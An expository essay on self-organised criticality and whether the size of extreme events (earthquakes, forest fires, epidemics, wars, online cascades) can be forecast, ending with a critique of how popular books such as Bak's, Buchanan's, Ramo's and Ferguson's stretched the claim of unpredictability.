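Sornette thinks Bak was right about some systems. He pictures the brain or the Earth's crust as many connected parts that slowly build up load and suddenly release it. If the connections are weak or the parts vary greatly, he expects self-organised criticality and unpredictable extremes. If the connections are strong and the parts are similar, he expects the parts to synchronise and produce dragon-kings at fairly regular intervals.

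Ivan Osorio and colleagues, including Sornette, tested this by giving rats a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the excitatory connections between neurons. In nine rats on low doses, the energies of the seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses, there was also an excess of large seizures, and their timing was more regular. This is good evidence that one kind of system can behave in both ways, but it does not show that anyone could have forecast a particular large seizure.

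The disagreement is therefore mostly about which real systems are in which state. Characteristic earthquakes would be the seismic equivalent of the large seizures. Sornette suggested identifying the faults where theory predicts such earthquakes, without using earthquake records, and then checking whether those faults have an excess of large earthquakes. He wrote in 2009 that nobody had done this. An excess mainly on the chosen faults would support his explanation, while no excess, or one equally common on other faults, would cast serious doubt on it.

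An excess of very large events would not by itself show that they are predictable. Researchers would also have to choose a measurement in advance and compare it before large and small events. On Bak's view, the measurement should not help to tell which events will become large. On Sornette's, it should change recognisably before the extremes, and alarms based on it should do better than equally long alarms at random times and, for earthquakes, better than ETAS. The work on pressure tanks comes closest to meeting this standard, but the published forecasts of market crashes and the studies of accelerating earthquake release do not meet it.

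## Fires, epidemics, wars and online cascades

Physicists have also applied self-organised criticality to forest fires, epidemics, wars and posts that spread online, all of which start small and occasionally grow enormous. These systems are easier to observe than a geological fault. Satellites can map dry forest, doctors can estimate how many people are immune, and a website can record every share of a post.

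### The forest-fire model

Bak, Chen and Tang proposed a forest-fire model in 1990, and two years later Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl added lightning to it. In their version, trees grow at random on the empty sites of a grid, and lightning occasionally strikes a random site. If it hits a tree, the fire instantly burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees.

The main setting is θ, the number of attempts to grow a tree between two lightning strikes. An attempt succeeds only on an empty site. If trees cover a share ρ of the grid, about (1 − ρ)θ new trees grow between strikes. Over the long run fires must burn as many trees as grow, so an average strike burns

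⟨*s*⟩ = (1 − ρ)θ

trees. If θ is 1,000 and trees cover 40 per cent of the grid, that is 600 trees. Rarer lightning makes the average fire larger.

Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1996), in *Forest fires and other examples of self-organized criticality*, presented the forest-fire model as self-organised critical. Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, reported that the areas of real fires follow a power law over many orders of magnitude, and that a simple forest-fire model behaves similarly. They concluded that one can estimate the risk of large fires from the numbers of small and medium ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes.

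Larger simulations undermined the claim that the model is critical. In *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, Grassberger used grids of up to 65,536 sites on a side and found that the power laws in earlier simulations were probably temporary. The density of trees also kept rising past 0.408, where earlier researchers had expected it to level off. Grassberger conjectured that it eventually reaches 0.593, the density at which randomly placed trees first form an endless connected cluster, but estimated very roughly that this would require a θ of about 10⁴⁰. In *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*, Pruessner and Jensen found that the model has characteristic scales, and a later review, *Self-organization without conservation* (2009), states that it is not critical.

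Palmieri and Jensen (2017), in *The Forest Fire Model Revisited*, accept that the model wanders near a critical point without settling on it, but think this may make it more realistic. Observations of rain and brain activity suggest that real systems behave the same way.

In the model, a lightning strike burns one connected cluster of trees, so anyone with a map of the trees can tell the size of the fire as soon as the lightning lands. A rough count of the trees near the strike also helps predict the size. Grassberger counted the trees in a square of nine by nine sites around each strike and found that, when θ was small, the average fire size increased steadily with the count. The relation was more complicated at large θ, where the densest patches tend to be small.

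### Whether real fires follow a power law

In *A derivation of the statistical characteristics of forest fires*, Lin and Rinaldi (2010) argue that Malamud and colleagues concluded more than their graphs support. In many data sets, small, medium and large fires follow different power laws, with the steepest decline among the largest. Lin and Rinaldi reproduced this pattern with a model that has a layer of undergrowth below the trees. Many of the model's small fires burn only the undergrowth, and its large fires burn both layers.

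The difference matters to anyone who uses small fires to estimate the risk of large ones. Suppose fires become 2.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in area up to 100 km², and ten times rarer with each tenfold increase above that. A forecaster who extends the first rule to 10,000 km² will expect 16 times too many fires of that size.

Other researchers use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of fire size follows a bell curve. *Multi-ignition fire complexes drive extreme fire years and impacts* (Scholten, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes fire sizes worldwide this way. *FireGen* (Hineman, Kleiber and colleagues, 2026) uses a shifted log-normal for northern California and lets the expected area vary with the dryness of the air. A log-normal distribution can arise without any critical state, when many independent factors multiply together.

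If fire sizes follow a log-normal distribution, the larger a fire gets, the less likely it is to grow another tenfold. With a median of 1 km² and a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm, 25 per cent of fires that reach 1 km² grow at least tenfold, compared with 9 per cent of those that reach 10 km² and 3 per cent of those that reach 100 km². Under a power law, the share would be the same at every size.

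Some research still supports the older view that forest fires show self-organised criticality (SOC). Aschwanden and Scholkmann (2025), in *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality*, compared 64 size distributions from many fields with the predictions of one SOC model and judged forest fires consistent with it. But agreement with a predicted exponent is weak evidence for the mechanism, because log-normal curves and combinations of power laws also fit fire data.

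The largest fires often form when separate fires merge, which violates another assumption of the sandpile model, that each avalanche starts from one disturbance. Scholten and colleagues used satellite images taken every 12 hours to identify these merged fires. In California, they made up 7 per cent of fires larger than 4 km² but 31 per cent of the area burned. The August Complex of 2020, the state's largest recorded fire, had ten starting points and burned 4,489 km².

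When Scholten and colleagues scattered the same number of ignitions at random over a map of fire risk, mergers were several orders of magnitude rarer, so chance does not explain the real ones. Real ignitions cluster because a dry thunderstorm can start hundreds of fires within days. A forecaster who sees several fires burning about 10 km apart in continuous forest therefore has a warning of a possible merger that a map of the first fire alone would not give.

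### What fuel and weather add

In *Machine learning to predict final fire size at the time of ignition*, Coffield, Graff and colleagues (2019) tested whether conditions at ignition can predict a fire's final size. They divided 1,168 fires from parts of Alaska where firefighters rarely intervene into three equal groups by final size: below 1.2 km², from 1.2 to 19.8 km², and above 19.8 km². They then used a decision tree to predict which group each fire belonged to.

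The best version used only two measurements: the share of spruce forest within 4 km, and the vapour pressure deficit (how much more moisture the air could hold) averaged over the five days after ignition. It classified 50 per cent of fires correctly, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. More complicated methods did no better, and wind speed alone was useless.

The tree was better at picking out large fires. It flagged 40 per cent of all ignitions, which included 65 per cent of the large fires and accounted for 75 per cent of the area burned. It also flagged about 27 per cent of the fires that stayed small or medium, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to about 0.62. That is much better than the 0.89 for the pile of steel beads, although a "large" fire here is any fire in the top third.

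Coffield and colleagues based these scores on the weather that actually occurred over the next five days, so a real forecast made at ignition would be less accurate. Firefighting also changes the result. In areas where crews fight fires more actively, only 34 per cent of the fires flagged as large became large, down from 53 per cent. *Escalating carbon emissions from North American boreal forest wildfires* uses 11 predictors for Alaska, including the level of firefighting, which together account for 43 per cent of the variation in final size.

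*Assessing wildfire extents in Siberian forests using machine learning* (Malashin, Masich and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher score for central Siberia, 88.8 per cent accuracy. But most fires there burn less than 2 hectares, so a program can score well by usually predicting a small fire. The miss rate for the few very large fires would be more informative.

Dry weather makes a large fire possible but not certain. Wang, Swystun and colleagues (2025), in *When is fire weather extreme enough for active fire spread in Canada?*, matched the daily growth of Canadian fires with local weather from 2001 to 2021. Fires burn most of their area on a few "spread days". Weather only moderately worse than the median was enough for a spread day, but on average only 22 to 30 per cent of days with suitable weather became one. *Exacerbating risk in human-ignited large fires over western United States*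 similarly looks for a dryness threshold above which moisture does little to stop an ignition from becoming a large fire. Above that threshold, knowing that the air is even drier should add little to a forecast.

Final size therefore depends heavily on how many spread days come before rain. The merged fires in California typically burned for 27 days, much longer than weather can be forecast reliably. A fire's size is thus unpredictable partly because the atmosphere is chaotic, and that chaos does not depend on the forest being in a critical state.

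### Limiting size without forecasting it

Forest managers can make large fires less likely without knowing where the next fire will start. One method is prescribed burning, in which crews light small fires to remove fuel. Similarly, snow-safety teams close a slope and set off small avalanches with explosives.

Turalska and Swami (2021), in *Greedy control of cascading failures in interdependent networks*, tested the principle on a sandpile model. They used a random network of 5,000 sites, each linked to four others, in which 5 per cent of the grains that moved disappeared. In the ordinary model, 37 per cent of added grains set off an avalanche. When they aimed more grains at sites that were ready to topple, small avalanches became more common and large ones rarer. When they aimed grains at sites with room to spare, avalanches became less frequent, but load built up and some avalanches spread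 through the whole network.

Accepting more small avalanches is not always worthwhile. Turalska and Swami counted a benefit for every grain that caused no avalanche and a loss that grew with the size of each avalanche. The ordinary model scored better than either strategy, but only because they had chosen the loss formula to produce that result. The best policy depends on how much worse one large failure is than many small ones.

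Evidence from real forests is encouraging but limited. *Long-term impacts of prescribed burning on regional extent and incidence of wildfires* (Boer et al., 2009) examined about 50 years of records from south-western Australia and found that prescribed burning reduced wildfires for up to six years. The fuel then grows back, so crews have to repeat the burns. Putting out every small fire can have the opposite effect. In the simulations in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, crews mostly stop fires in mild conditions, so a larger share of the burning happens in extreme conditions.

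Prescribed burning also relies on forecasting whether a new fire will stay small. Crews choose damp, calm days because fires are then usually controllable. They sometimes misjudge, as in 2022, when a prescribed burn in New Mexico escaped and became part of the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history.

The method would not work for earthquakes even if engineers could trigger them safely. A magnitude 7 earthquake releases as much seismic moment as about 32,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4. With *b* = 1, the Gutenberg–Richter law gives only about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more for each one of magnitude 7 or more.

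### Epidemics

An epidemic resembles a forest fire in which susceptible people are the trees and an infected visitor is the spark. In *Power laws governing epidemics in isolated populations* (1996), Rhodes and Anderson found that the sizes of measles outbreaks in the Faroe Islands followed a power law. Measles repeatedly died out on the islands, and births increased the number of susceptible children until someone brought the virus back. A grid model of people infecting their neighbours gave similar exponents. This is one of the better candidates for SOC outside physics, because susceptible people do accumulate slowly and outbreaks do spread quickly. The same explanation does not apply to large cities, where measles hardly ever died out before vaccination.

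The number of susceptible people also helps predict an epidemic's size. Suppose everyone is susceptible at first and mixes freely, and each case infects *R*₀ others on average. If the disease takes off, the share *z* of people it eventually infects satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*R*₀*z*)

In the standard epidemic model, 94 per cent of the population is eventually infected when *R*₀ is 3 and 80 per cent when it is 2, so a rough estimate of *R*₀ is good enough for a highly contagious disease. Small errors matter much more close to the critical value of 1, where an *R*₀ of 1.2 gives 31 per cent and 1.1 gives 18 per cent.

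People do not keep mixing freely during a serious epidemic, and their response can push it close to that critical value. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, using a model of Spain's first coronavirus lockdown. People enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*. Each infected person would infect β others a day if everyone were circulating, and stops being infectious at a rate γ. While few people have been infected, the number of current infections *I* grows as

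ln(*I*(*t*)/*I*₀) = β[*pt*/(*p* + *q*) + *q*(1 − e^(−(*p* + *q*)*t*))/(*p* + *q*)²] − γ*t*

In the long run, a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) of people remains in circulation. Infections eventually fall if β*p*/(*p* + *q*) is less than γ and keep rising if it is greater.

Take two epidemics with β = 0.4 and with γ and *q* both 0.1 per day. They differ only in *p*, the rate at which people leave confinement:

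| Days since lockdown | Infections relative to the start, *p* = 0.03 | Infections relative to the start, *p* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 6.7 | 18 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 32 |

After ten days the two epidemics differ by only 4 per cent. Errors in reported cases could easily hide that difference, so a forecaster cannot tell from the case counts which epidemic is under way. Yet the first peaks on day 28, while the second continues to grow until it runs short of susceptible people.

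Castro and colleagues found the same problem when they fitted their model to Spanish data. They could not tell from a slowdown in new cases when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce one. The range of possible outcomes stayed narrow for a short time and then widened extremely fast. This also happened with error-free artificial data, so better case counts alone would not solve the problem. They concluded that forecasters can reliably give only the probabilities of different outcomes.

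Evidence from the United States is consistent with this. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared real-time forecasts and found that errors were three to five times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead.

An epidemic's size is therefore hard to forecast for a different reason from the one Bak gave. The model of Castro and colleagues contains only averages over the whole population, with no scattered local details. Its forecasts fail because exponential growth magnifies a small error in one average, much as in a chaotic system.

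### Wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pioneer of weather forecasting, spent years compiling a list of wars since 1820. He gave each war a magnitude equal to the logarithm of the number of deaths, and found that the frequency of wars fell steadily as their magnitude rose. In *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman fitted a power law to later data on wars between states. In his fit, wars with ten times as many deaths were only about 2.6 times rarer.

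Cederman proposed self-organised criticality as the explanation. In his computer model, states on a grid collect resources from their provinces and attack neighbours they calculate they can beat. New technology slowly lets them project power over longer distances, which upsets the balance between them, as falling grains upset a sandpile. A war can spread because fighting nearby makes other states more likely to attack. The model produced a power law only when it included both technological change and this influence of nearby wars.

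The model shows that such a process could produce the pattern in Richardson's data, but not that it did. Nobody has measured the tension that supposedly builds up between states and checked whether wars release it, and there are too few data to distinguish well between explanations.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the death tolls were consistent with a power law in which the chance of exceeding *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −0.53. Under this power law, a war that has passed 7,000 deaths has about a 30 per cent chance of reaching 70,000 and a 2 per cent chance of reaching 10 million.

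Clauset mainly asked whether the scarcity of very large wars since 1945 shows that the world has become more peaceful. Even if the process that generates wars has not changed, a distribution with such a heavy tail often produces long quiet periods by chance. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could establish a change. These figures describe wars in general and do not show whether someone who knew the states, armies and alliances involved could forecast the size of a particular war more accurately.

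Forecasting contests come closer to testing that, although entrants predict monthly deaths rather than the total for a whole war. Researchers at the Violence Early-Warning System asked 15 teams to forecast how deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Vesco and colleagues reported in *United They Stand* (2022) that a combination of the models did better than the average individual model. For the next contest, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, the organisers asked for a probability distribution of deaths instead of a single number, which can hide a small chance of a disaster.

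*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2022) tested models that predict violence a year ahead, using two decades of unusually detailed local records from Colombia and Indonesia and hundreds of possible risk factors. The models reliably found places where violence was persistent but were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalation. Forecasters can therefore identify many places that are prone to violence, but they have had little success in predicting how far it will grow.

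### Online cascades

When someone shares a post, some of their contacts may share it again. Most of these cascades end almost immediately, while a few reach millions of people. In *Competition-Induced Criticality in a Model of Meme Popularity* (2014), Gleeson and colleagues suggested why cascade sizes often look like a power law. In their model, posts compete for limited attention, so each share can lead to only about one more on average. This makes each cascade a nearly critical branching process, without any slow build-up of load.

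In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to forecast the size of Twitter cascades before they began. They collected about 850 million posts containing links and gave their models information about each post's content, its author and the author's past success. The best model accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in cascade size, which makes the typical error about 24 per cent smaller than if the model had always guessed the average. The author's past success was much more useful for prediction than the post's content.

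A simulation of cascades on an artificial network tested whether better data could remove the remaining error. Forecasts could be much more accurate if all posts were equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Even slight differences in appeal, or slight errors in measuring it, sharply reduced the best possible accuracy. Cascades from two posts with identical starting conditions can also reach different sizes, because who sees and shares the posts depends on chance.

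In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) waited until a photo on Facebook had been shared *k* times, then forecast whether it would reach the median final size of all cascades that had got that far. This median was about 2*k*, so they were roughly forecasting whether the cascade would double. Half of the cascades did, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

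After five shares, their program was right 79.5 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.877, and its accuracy improved as more shares came in. The speed of the early shares was the most useful information, and the content of the photo helped little. In another test, the program had to pick which of ten cascades of the same photo would become the largest. It was right about half the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Since the photo was identical, its appeal could not explain this success.

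The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, because Cheng and colleagues left out cascades with fewer than five shares and asked only a yes-or-no question. But early growth does help, because a forecaster who has seen the first five shares no longer has to predict whether the first few readers will share the post or whether any of them has a large audience. Fast sharing also suggests that many people are seeing the post now, which improves the forecast in the same way as knowing the number of failures under way in a branching process.

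This advantage applies only to the next stage of growth. A photo's share count has to double about ten times to go from five to 5,000. If each forecast were right 79.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a forecaster would get all ten right only about 10 per cent of the time.

### Where measurable conditions limit size

Of these four systems, fires depend most clearly on conditions measurable beforehand. A wet forest or one broken up by recent burns cannot easily support a huge fire. *Global data-driven prediction of fire activity* reports that fuel and ignition data also improve forecasts of where fires will occur. Once the forest is dry and continuous, the remaining uncertainty comes largely from later weather, other ignitions and firefighting.

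The number of susceptible people sets an upper limit on the size of an epidemic, and vaccination can lower that limit well before an outbreak. The limit is a good guide to the final size only when the disease spreads easily and people do not change their behaviour. For wars, the populations and armies of the states involved set a limit, but it rises whenever another state joins. The number of users limits the size of an online cascade, but nearly every cascade is so much smaller that this limit is almost no help in forecasting its size.

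Early growth is most useful for forecasting an event's final size when observers can measure it quickly and the process has many steps left. Facebook, for example, can record the first five shares of a photo that will eventually get thousands. Seismologists have much less success forecasting an earthquake's final size from the first seconds of rupture, even though they also observe growth directly. This difference is a reason not to apply a conclusion about forecasting one system to another merely because event sizes in both follow a power law.

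## How popular books spread the claim

Popular writers applied one conclusion to earthquakes, markets and wars alike, and Bak was the first to do so. In January 1991, he and his colleagues introduced the theory to readers of Scientific American. The summary printed with their article made the fairly modest claim that self-organised criticality "may explain the dynamics of earthquakes, economic markets and ecosystems".

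Over the next twenty years, the claim changed in three ways as writers retold it. They turned statements about models into statements about the world, and "nobody can predict this event precisely" into "no forecast is of any use". Some writers also stopped distinguishing the size of the next event, which Bak thought nobody could know, from how often large events happen, which he thought anyone could read from a graph.

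### Bak's own book

Bak wrote in the preface to *How Nature Works* (1996) that, according to the theory, catastrophes can occur "for no reason whatsoever". His research papers made the weaker claim that a catastrophe needs no special trigger. The arrangement of the grains explains every large avalanche in the sandpile. Bak was more careful about mass extinctions, writing that the theory cannot rule out a volcano or a meteorite as the cause.

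Bak and Chen had been more exact a year earlier, when they wrote in a chapter for specialists that forecasting was difficult because information was missing. The research was also more mixed than a lay reader would have guessed, since Pepke and Carlson had published forecasts for model faults in 1994.

Readers of the book could still learn how often large earthquakes happen, because Bak explained the Gutenberg–Richter law. The economist Steven Postrel took up the distinction in *Of Sand and Cities*, published in Reason. He explained that we cannot use such laws to predict what will happen next, but that they do limit the patterns we can expect.

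Postrel liked the book but thought a shared statistical pattern was not enough to support Bak's universal theory. IQ scores and the scatter of missiles around a target both follow a bell curve, but nobody concludes that they share a mechanism. He found the argument most persuasive for earthquakes, where plates slowly load a fault and friction keeps it from slipping, and least persuasive for economics, where Bak modelled business cycles without presenting data to show that they follow a power law.

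Other reviewers had similar doubts. Times Higher Education's *The world in a grain of sand?* questioned the use of calling earthquakes self-organised critical if the theory could not predict anything specific about the next one. Lipton, in the London Review of Books, found the tone grandiose and thought the book's many graphs and pictures served mainly as rhetoric. Shalizi, who helped devise the standard test for power laws, complained that Bak and his "disciples" sometimes seemed to lay claim to everything that followed such a law.

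The book reached seismologists. Geller and colleagues cited it in their 1997 paper for the statement that critical systems look alike at every scale. For the more important statement, that an earthquake's growth depends on countless fine details, they cited research papers, two of which date from 1972 and 1979, years before the sandpile model. Before Bak gave them a theory, some seismologists already had reasons to doubt that anyone could forecast an earthquake's size, so the book did not create that doubt.

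### Wars and history in *Ubiquity*

The physicist and science writer Mark Buchanan took the argument much further in *Ubiquity* (2000), which moves from earthquakes and forest fires to markets, scientific revolutions and wars. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, announced "a new law of nature" with footprints "virtually everywhere". The bookshop Port Book and News quotes Bak's endorsement on its page for *Ubiquity*: "This is the book I wish I had written."

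Buchanan (2000), in *The search for a grain of truth in a pile of rice*, applied the argument to history in the week the book appeared. He imagined a historian trying to explain a great avalanche in a rice pile. The historian would find nothing special about the last grain and "nothing unusual about the condition of the pile at that moment". Buchanan then cited Richardson's statistics on 82 wars, which follow a power law, and concluded that armed conflicts have no typical size and are "utterly unforeseeable".

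The statement about the last grain is correct, but the one about the pile was a guess. Later work on the Manna model showed that the guess is wrong for the largest avalanches, which happen when the grid is unusually full.

The lack of a typical size also doesn't imply that a war is unforeseeable, since a power law gives definite odds that a war which has reached one size will reach a larger one. Buchanan also relied on the historian Paul Kennedy, who had suggested that tension builds when a country's power no longer matches its economic strength. If so, a historian could try to measure the mismatch, and a large one would be a warning. Buchanan conceded at the end that it was "debatable" whether historians could learn anything useful from rice.

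After an earthquake killed tens of thousands of people in Gujarat, India, Buchanan (2001) wrote in the New Statesman article *Is earthquake prediction just literature?* that if the crust is critical, no amount of data may ever allow a prediction "even of the rough timing or magnitude" of the next earthquake. Bak's argument about scattered details is a good reason to doubt precise predictions, but a rough prediction might need much less information.

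In the same article, Buchanan also recommended estimating how likely an earthquake of a given size is in a given region over a number of years. He thought these estimates might be enough for building codes and emergency plans. Readers who remember only that earthquakes are unpredictable miss this more useful part of the article.

Reviewers enjoyed *Ubiquity* but mostly doubted its largest claims. The University of York's *Ubiquity* (2002), a reader's review, called the explanations of social events more speculative than those of physical ones. Kirkus Reviews' *Ubiquity* described the underlying law as "very much a work in progress". Physics World's *History found in a grain of sand* (2000) suggested that Buchanan was perhaps "giving up too easily" on prediction. Its reviewer thought that someone who understood the real system might find signs before a large event, such as the density of trees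 and underbrush before a fire or the attitudes of citizens before a war. Alaskan forecasts based on spruce cover and dry air later showed that this was a good guess for fires.

The same review describes the book's oddest example, a Danish experiment in which physicists shattered frozen potatoes and counted the pieces. Pieces twice as large were six times rarer, from 100 grams down to a thousandth of a gram. This is a power law, but the experiment is a poor example of the sandpile model because a potato that breaks once has not been loaded slowly and does not return to a critical state afterwards.

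In the most thorough criticism, the philosopher Roman Frigg (2002, in *Ubiquity*) argued that self-organised criticality is not a general theory in the way that thermodynamics is. Physicists apply thermodynamics by showing that a new system obeys its principles, but they usually apply self-organised criticality by renaming the parts of an existing model. Bak had written that his model of evolution could become an earthquake model "simply by a change in terminology". On Frigg's account, the models of sandpiles, faults and traffic jams share some mathematics, much as models of a spring and of unemployment might both use linear equations.

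Buchanan had already argued in the book that a crude model may be good enough, because very different materials can behave identically at a critical point, a phenomenon called universality. Frigg answered that the general theory of universality covers only systems in equilibrium, and slowly loaded piles are not in equilibrium. Some details the model omits also matter, since adding the inertia of real grains destroys its critical behaviour.

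Frigg accepted a few applications of self-organised criticality, including traffic jams, and thought the sandpile could be a useful metaphor for history because it might make historians' thinking less rigid. This seems right. Historians can use the metaphor as a reason to look for slow build-up and chain reactions, but it cannot establish that wars are unforeseeable.

### The sandpile in politics

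Al Gore had used the metaphor even earlier, in *Earth in the Balance* (1992). Gore, who had visited Bak, called the theory "irresistible as a metaphor" and applied it to human life. In his account, a personality builds up like a sandpile until it reaches a critical state, after which each new experience affects the whole person, and a midlife crisis is a kind of avalanche. The economist Paul Krugman quoted the passage in *Algorithms*, a column for Slate in February 1998.

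That passage does not discuss forecasting. Krugman called it silly but harmless, and worried more that a President Gore might take policy advice from the scientists he admired. He also quoted the geologist Nathan Winslow, who had warned that a theory can gain momentum in popular science that its "actual scientific credibility" may not justify. Gore's visit and his borrowing are documented, but Krugman did not identify any policy that resulted from them. Kirkus Reviews thought Gore's analogies went on too long to be helpful.

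Joshua Cooper Ramo, a managing director at the consulting firm Kissinger Associates, made the sandpile the central image of *The Age of the Unthinkable* (2009), a book about foreign policy. In passages quoted in Farnam Street's *A Cascade of Sand*, he wrote that the sandpile requires us to accept "the basic unpredictability of the global order" and that Bak regarded "sandpile energy" as one of the fundamental forces of nature. Physicists reserve the term "fundamental forces" for forces such as gravity and electromagnetism. The sandpile is a model of how failures spread, and it contains no new kind of energy.

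Ramo compared Bak's world to "a constantly spinning revolver in a game of Russian roulette". The comparison undermines his point, because an event can be unpredictable in Bak's sense while its frequency is known exactly. If a player spins a six-chamber revolver with one bullet before every shot, nobody can say which shot will be fatal, but the chance is one in six each time, and knowing that is enough to decide not to play.

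According to the Taipei Times (2009), Ramo also enthusiastically cited a study of hundreds of experts' predictions about politics and economics. Five years later, the experts with wide-ranging curiosity had proved far more accurate than those committed to a few big ideas. But if some people forecast world affairs much better than others, world affairs are partly predictable.

The newspaper's reviewer admired Ramo's account of a dangerous world but found his remedies vague. Edward Marks, a retired American ambassador, was more critical. In his review, *The Age of the Unthinkable*, Marks (2009) understood Ramo to be saying that precedent and experience are essentially useless, and objected that nationalism, religion and the willingness to go to war have not disappeared. Hezbollah might represent a completely new kind of challenge, he wrote, "but does Russia?" Bak's theory does not support discarding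 experience, because even in a sandpile we can learn from past avalanches how often large ones occur.

The historian Niall Ferguson used the theory to argue that empires collapse suddenly. His essay is a clear case of a claim changing in retelling, because he published it in two versions. In *Complexity and Collapse*, published in Foreign Affairs, Ferguson (2010) wrote that a forest before a fire is in a state of self-organised criticality, and that it is "very hard to say" whether the fire will be small or huge. He then added that a fire twice as large as last year's is roughly four, six or eight times less likely. If the same rule holds for larger fires, one ten times as large is between 100 and 1,000 times less likely. These figures describe how often fires of different sizes occur, whether or not they are accurate for real forests.

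The shorter version, *America, the fragile empire* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), takes up the same question of whether a fire will be small or huge and calls the answer "nearly impossible to predict". It omits the sentence about relative frequency, probably because Ferguson or an editor needed the space. Newspaper readers therefore learned about this limit on prediction but not that the theory does describe how often fires of different sizes occur relative to one another.

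Ferguson also changed the theory in both versions. He described complex systems as stable until they "go critical" and collapse, whereas in Bak's theory the critical state is the normal one. The longer essay also mixes self-organised criticality with chaos by putting a grain of sand and a butterfly that causes a hurricane in the same sentence.

Ferguson's account of causes is nearly the reverse of Bak's. He argued that historians look too far back for the origins of disasters, and that the diplomatic blunders of summer 1914 caused the First World War. Bak thought that such triggers, like the last grain dropped on a sandpile before an avalanche, explained very little.

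Ferguson then offered something close to a forecast. He wrote that most empires fall during fiscal crises, and that the American deficit of about 11 per cent of GDP should therefore cause alarm. This treats public debt as a precursor. It may be a good one, but proposing any precursor contradicts the claim that collapses come without warning.

The essay reached at least one course on nuclear safety. *Accidents Occurrence* (Ragheb, 2021), a chapter of the course notes, quotes Ferguson's description of complex systems near the start. Bak's book also reached people who manage risk. Husdal describes in *Book Review* finding it while researching the vulnerability of transport networks, after reading an article that ranked the sandpile alongside Adam Smith's invisible hand in its relevance to business and society.

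### In the classroom

Downey's textbook *Think Complexity* teaches students to program the sandpile and test it themselves. Downey (2012) published part of the chapter online, and LibreTexts reproduces the full discussion, which includes some conditions that popular books leave out. Downey writes that large earthquakes need no special explanation "if these models are right", and that wars and revolutions may be fundamentally unpredictable if social systems really are self-organised critical. Downey also applies the idea to accidents in nuclear power plants, if the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" is correct.

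Downey writes, without qualification, that it is impossible to look at a critical system and say whether a large avalanche is "due". This is incorrect for the book's own sandpile model, because a student who has programmed it can try every possible next grain on a copy of the grid. The statement is reasonable only for an observer who cannot see the grains.

The Runestone Academy edition adds a quiz question about what we can say about war if war is self-organised critical. The correct answer is given as "Unpredictable and unexplainable". The question keeps Downey's "if", but the answer contradicts his text, where he explains a large avalanche by the structure of the whole system.

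Another teaching page, Columbia University's *Bak's Sandpile Experiment*, tells students that Bak built an apparatus that dripped sand onto a circular plate, but the founding papers describe a computer program. Large piles of real sand do not behave as the model does, but students who believe that Bak discovered the behaviour in real sand will have no reason to ask whether they do.

### How Taleb's argument differs

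Readers often meet Bak's sandpile alongside the "black swans" of the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb, whom Ferguson cites in the same essay. Quillette's *Doom* (2021) quotes a definition of a black swan as an event that seems impossible "on the basis of our limited experience". This definition depends on the observer, so an event could be a black swan to one person and routine to another. It doesn't require slow loading, chain reactions or a critical state.

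The two arguments also lead to different conclusions about estimating how often large events occur. In Bak's view, a record of small earthquakes shows how often large ones should occur. Taleb distrusts that kind of extrapolation because we have the least data on the rarest events.

When few events have been recorded, estimates of the chance of a very large one can be very uncertain. Suppose the chance of an event exceeding a given size falls as a power of the size, and 25 past events give an exponent of −1, with a standard error of 0.2. The chance that an event grows to 1,000 times the minimum size in the record is about 1 in 250 if the exponent is −0.8, and about 1 in 4,000 if it is −1.2. Both exponents are consistent with the data, and both estimates assume that the power law continues that far. Earthquake catalogues contain many thousands of events, so the exponent is much better known,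 and the main uncertainty is the size at which the power law stops holding.

There are good reasons to say the frequency of some disasters is unknown, but they come from scarce data, not from the sandpile model. A writer who moves from Bak's argument to Taleb's without saying so makes self-organised criticality appear to support a conclusion that does not follow from it.

Ferguson's 2021 book *Doom* places dragon-kings beside black swans as types of catastrophe. Quillette's review of the book similarly blurs the term's meaning, defining dragon-kings as vast disasters outside the normal power law. The definition leaves out Sornette's reason for inventing the term, which was that such events might be forecast.

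### What people believe

The best poll on the subject comes from before Bak's book. In September 1995, eight months after the Kobe earthquake, the Japanese prime minister's office asked the public whether the expected Tokai earthquake could be predicted. Geller and colleagues give the results:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It could be predicted | 34.6% |
| It could not be predicted | 44.5% |
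| Don't know, or another answer | 20.9% |

About half of the first group, or 17 per cent of everyone asked, thought that all earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more could be predicted. The answers concern one famous earthquake for which the government had built a warning system, so they are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. They also do not distinguish predicting when an earthquake will start from predicting how large it will become.

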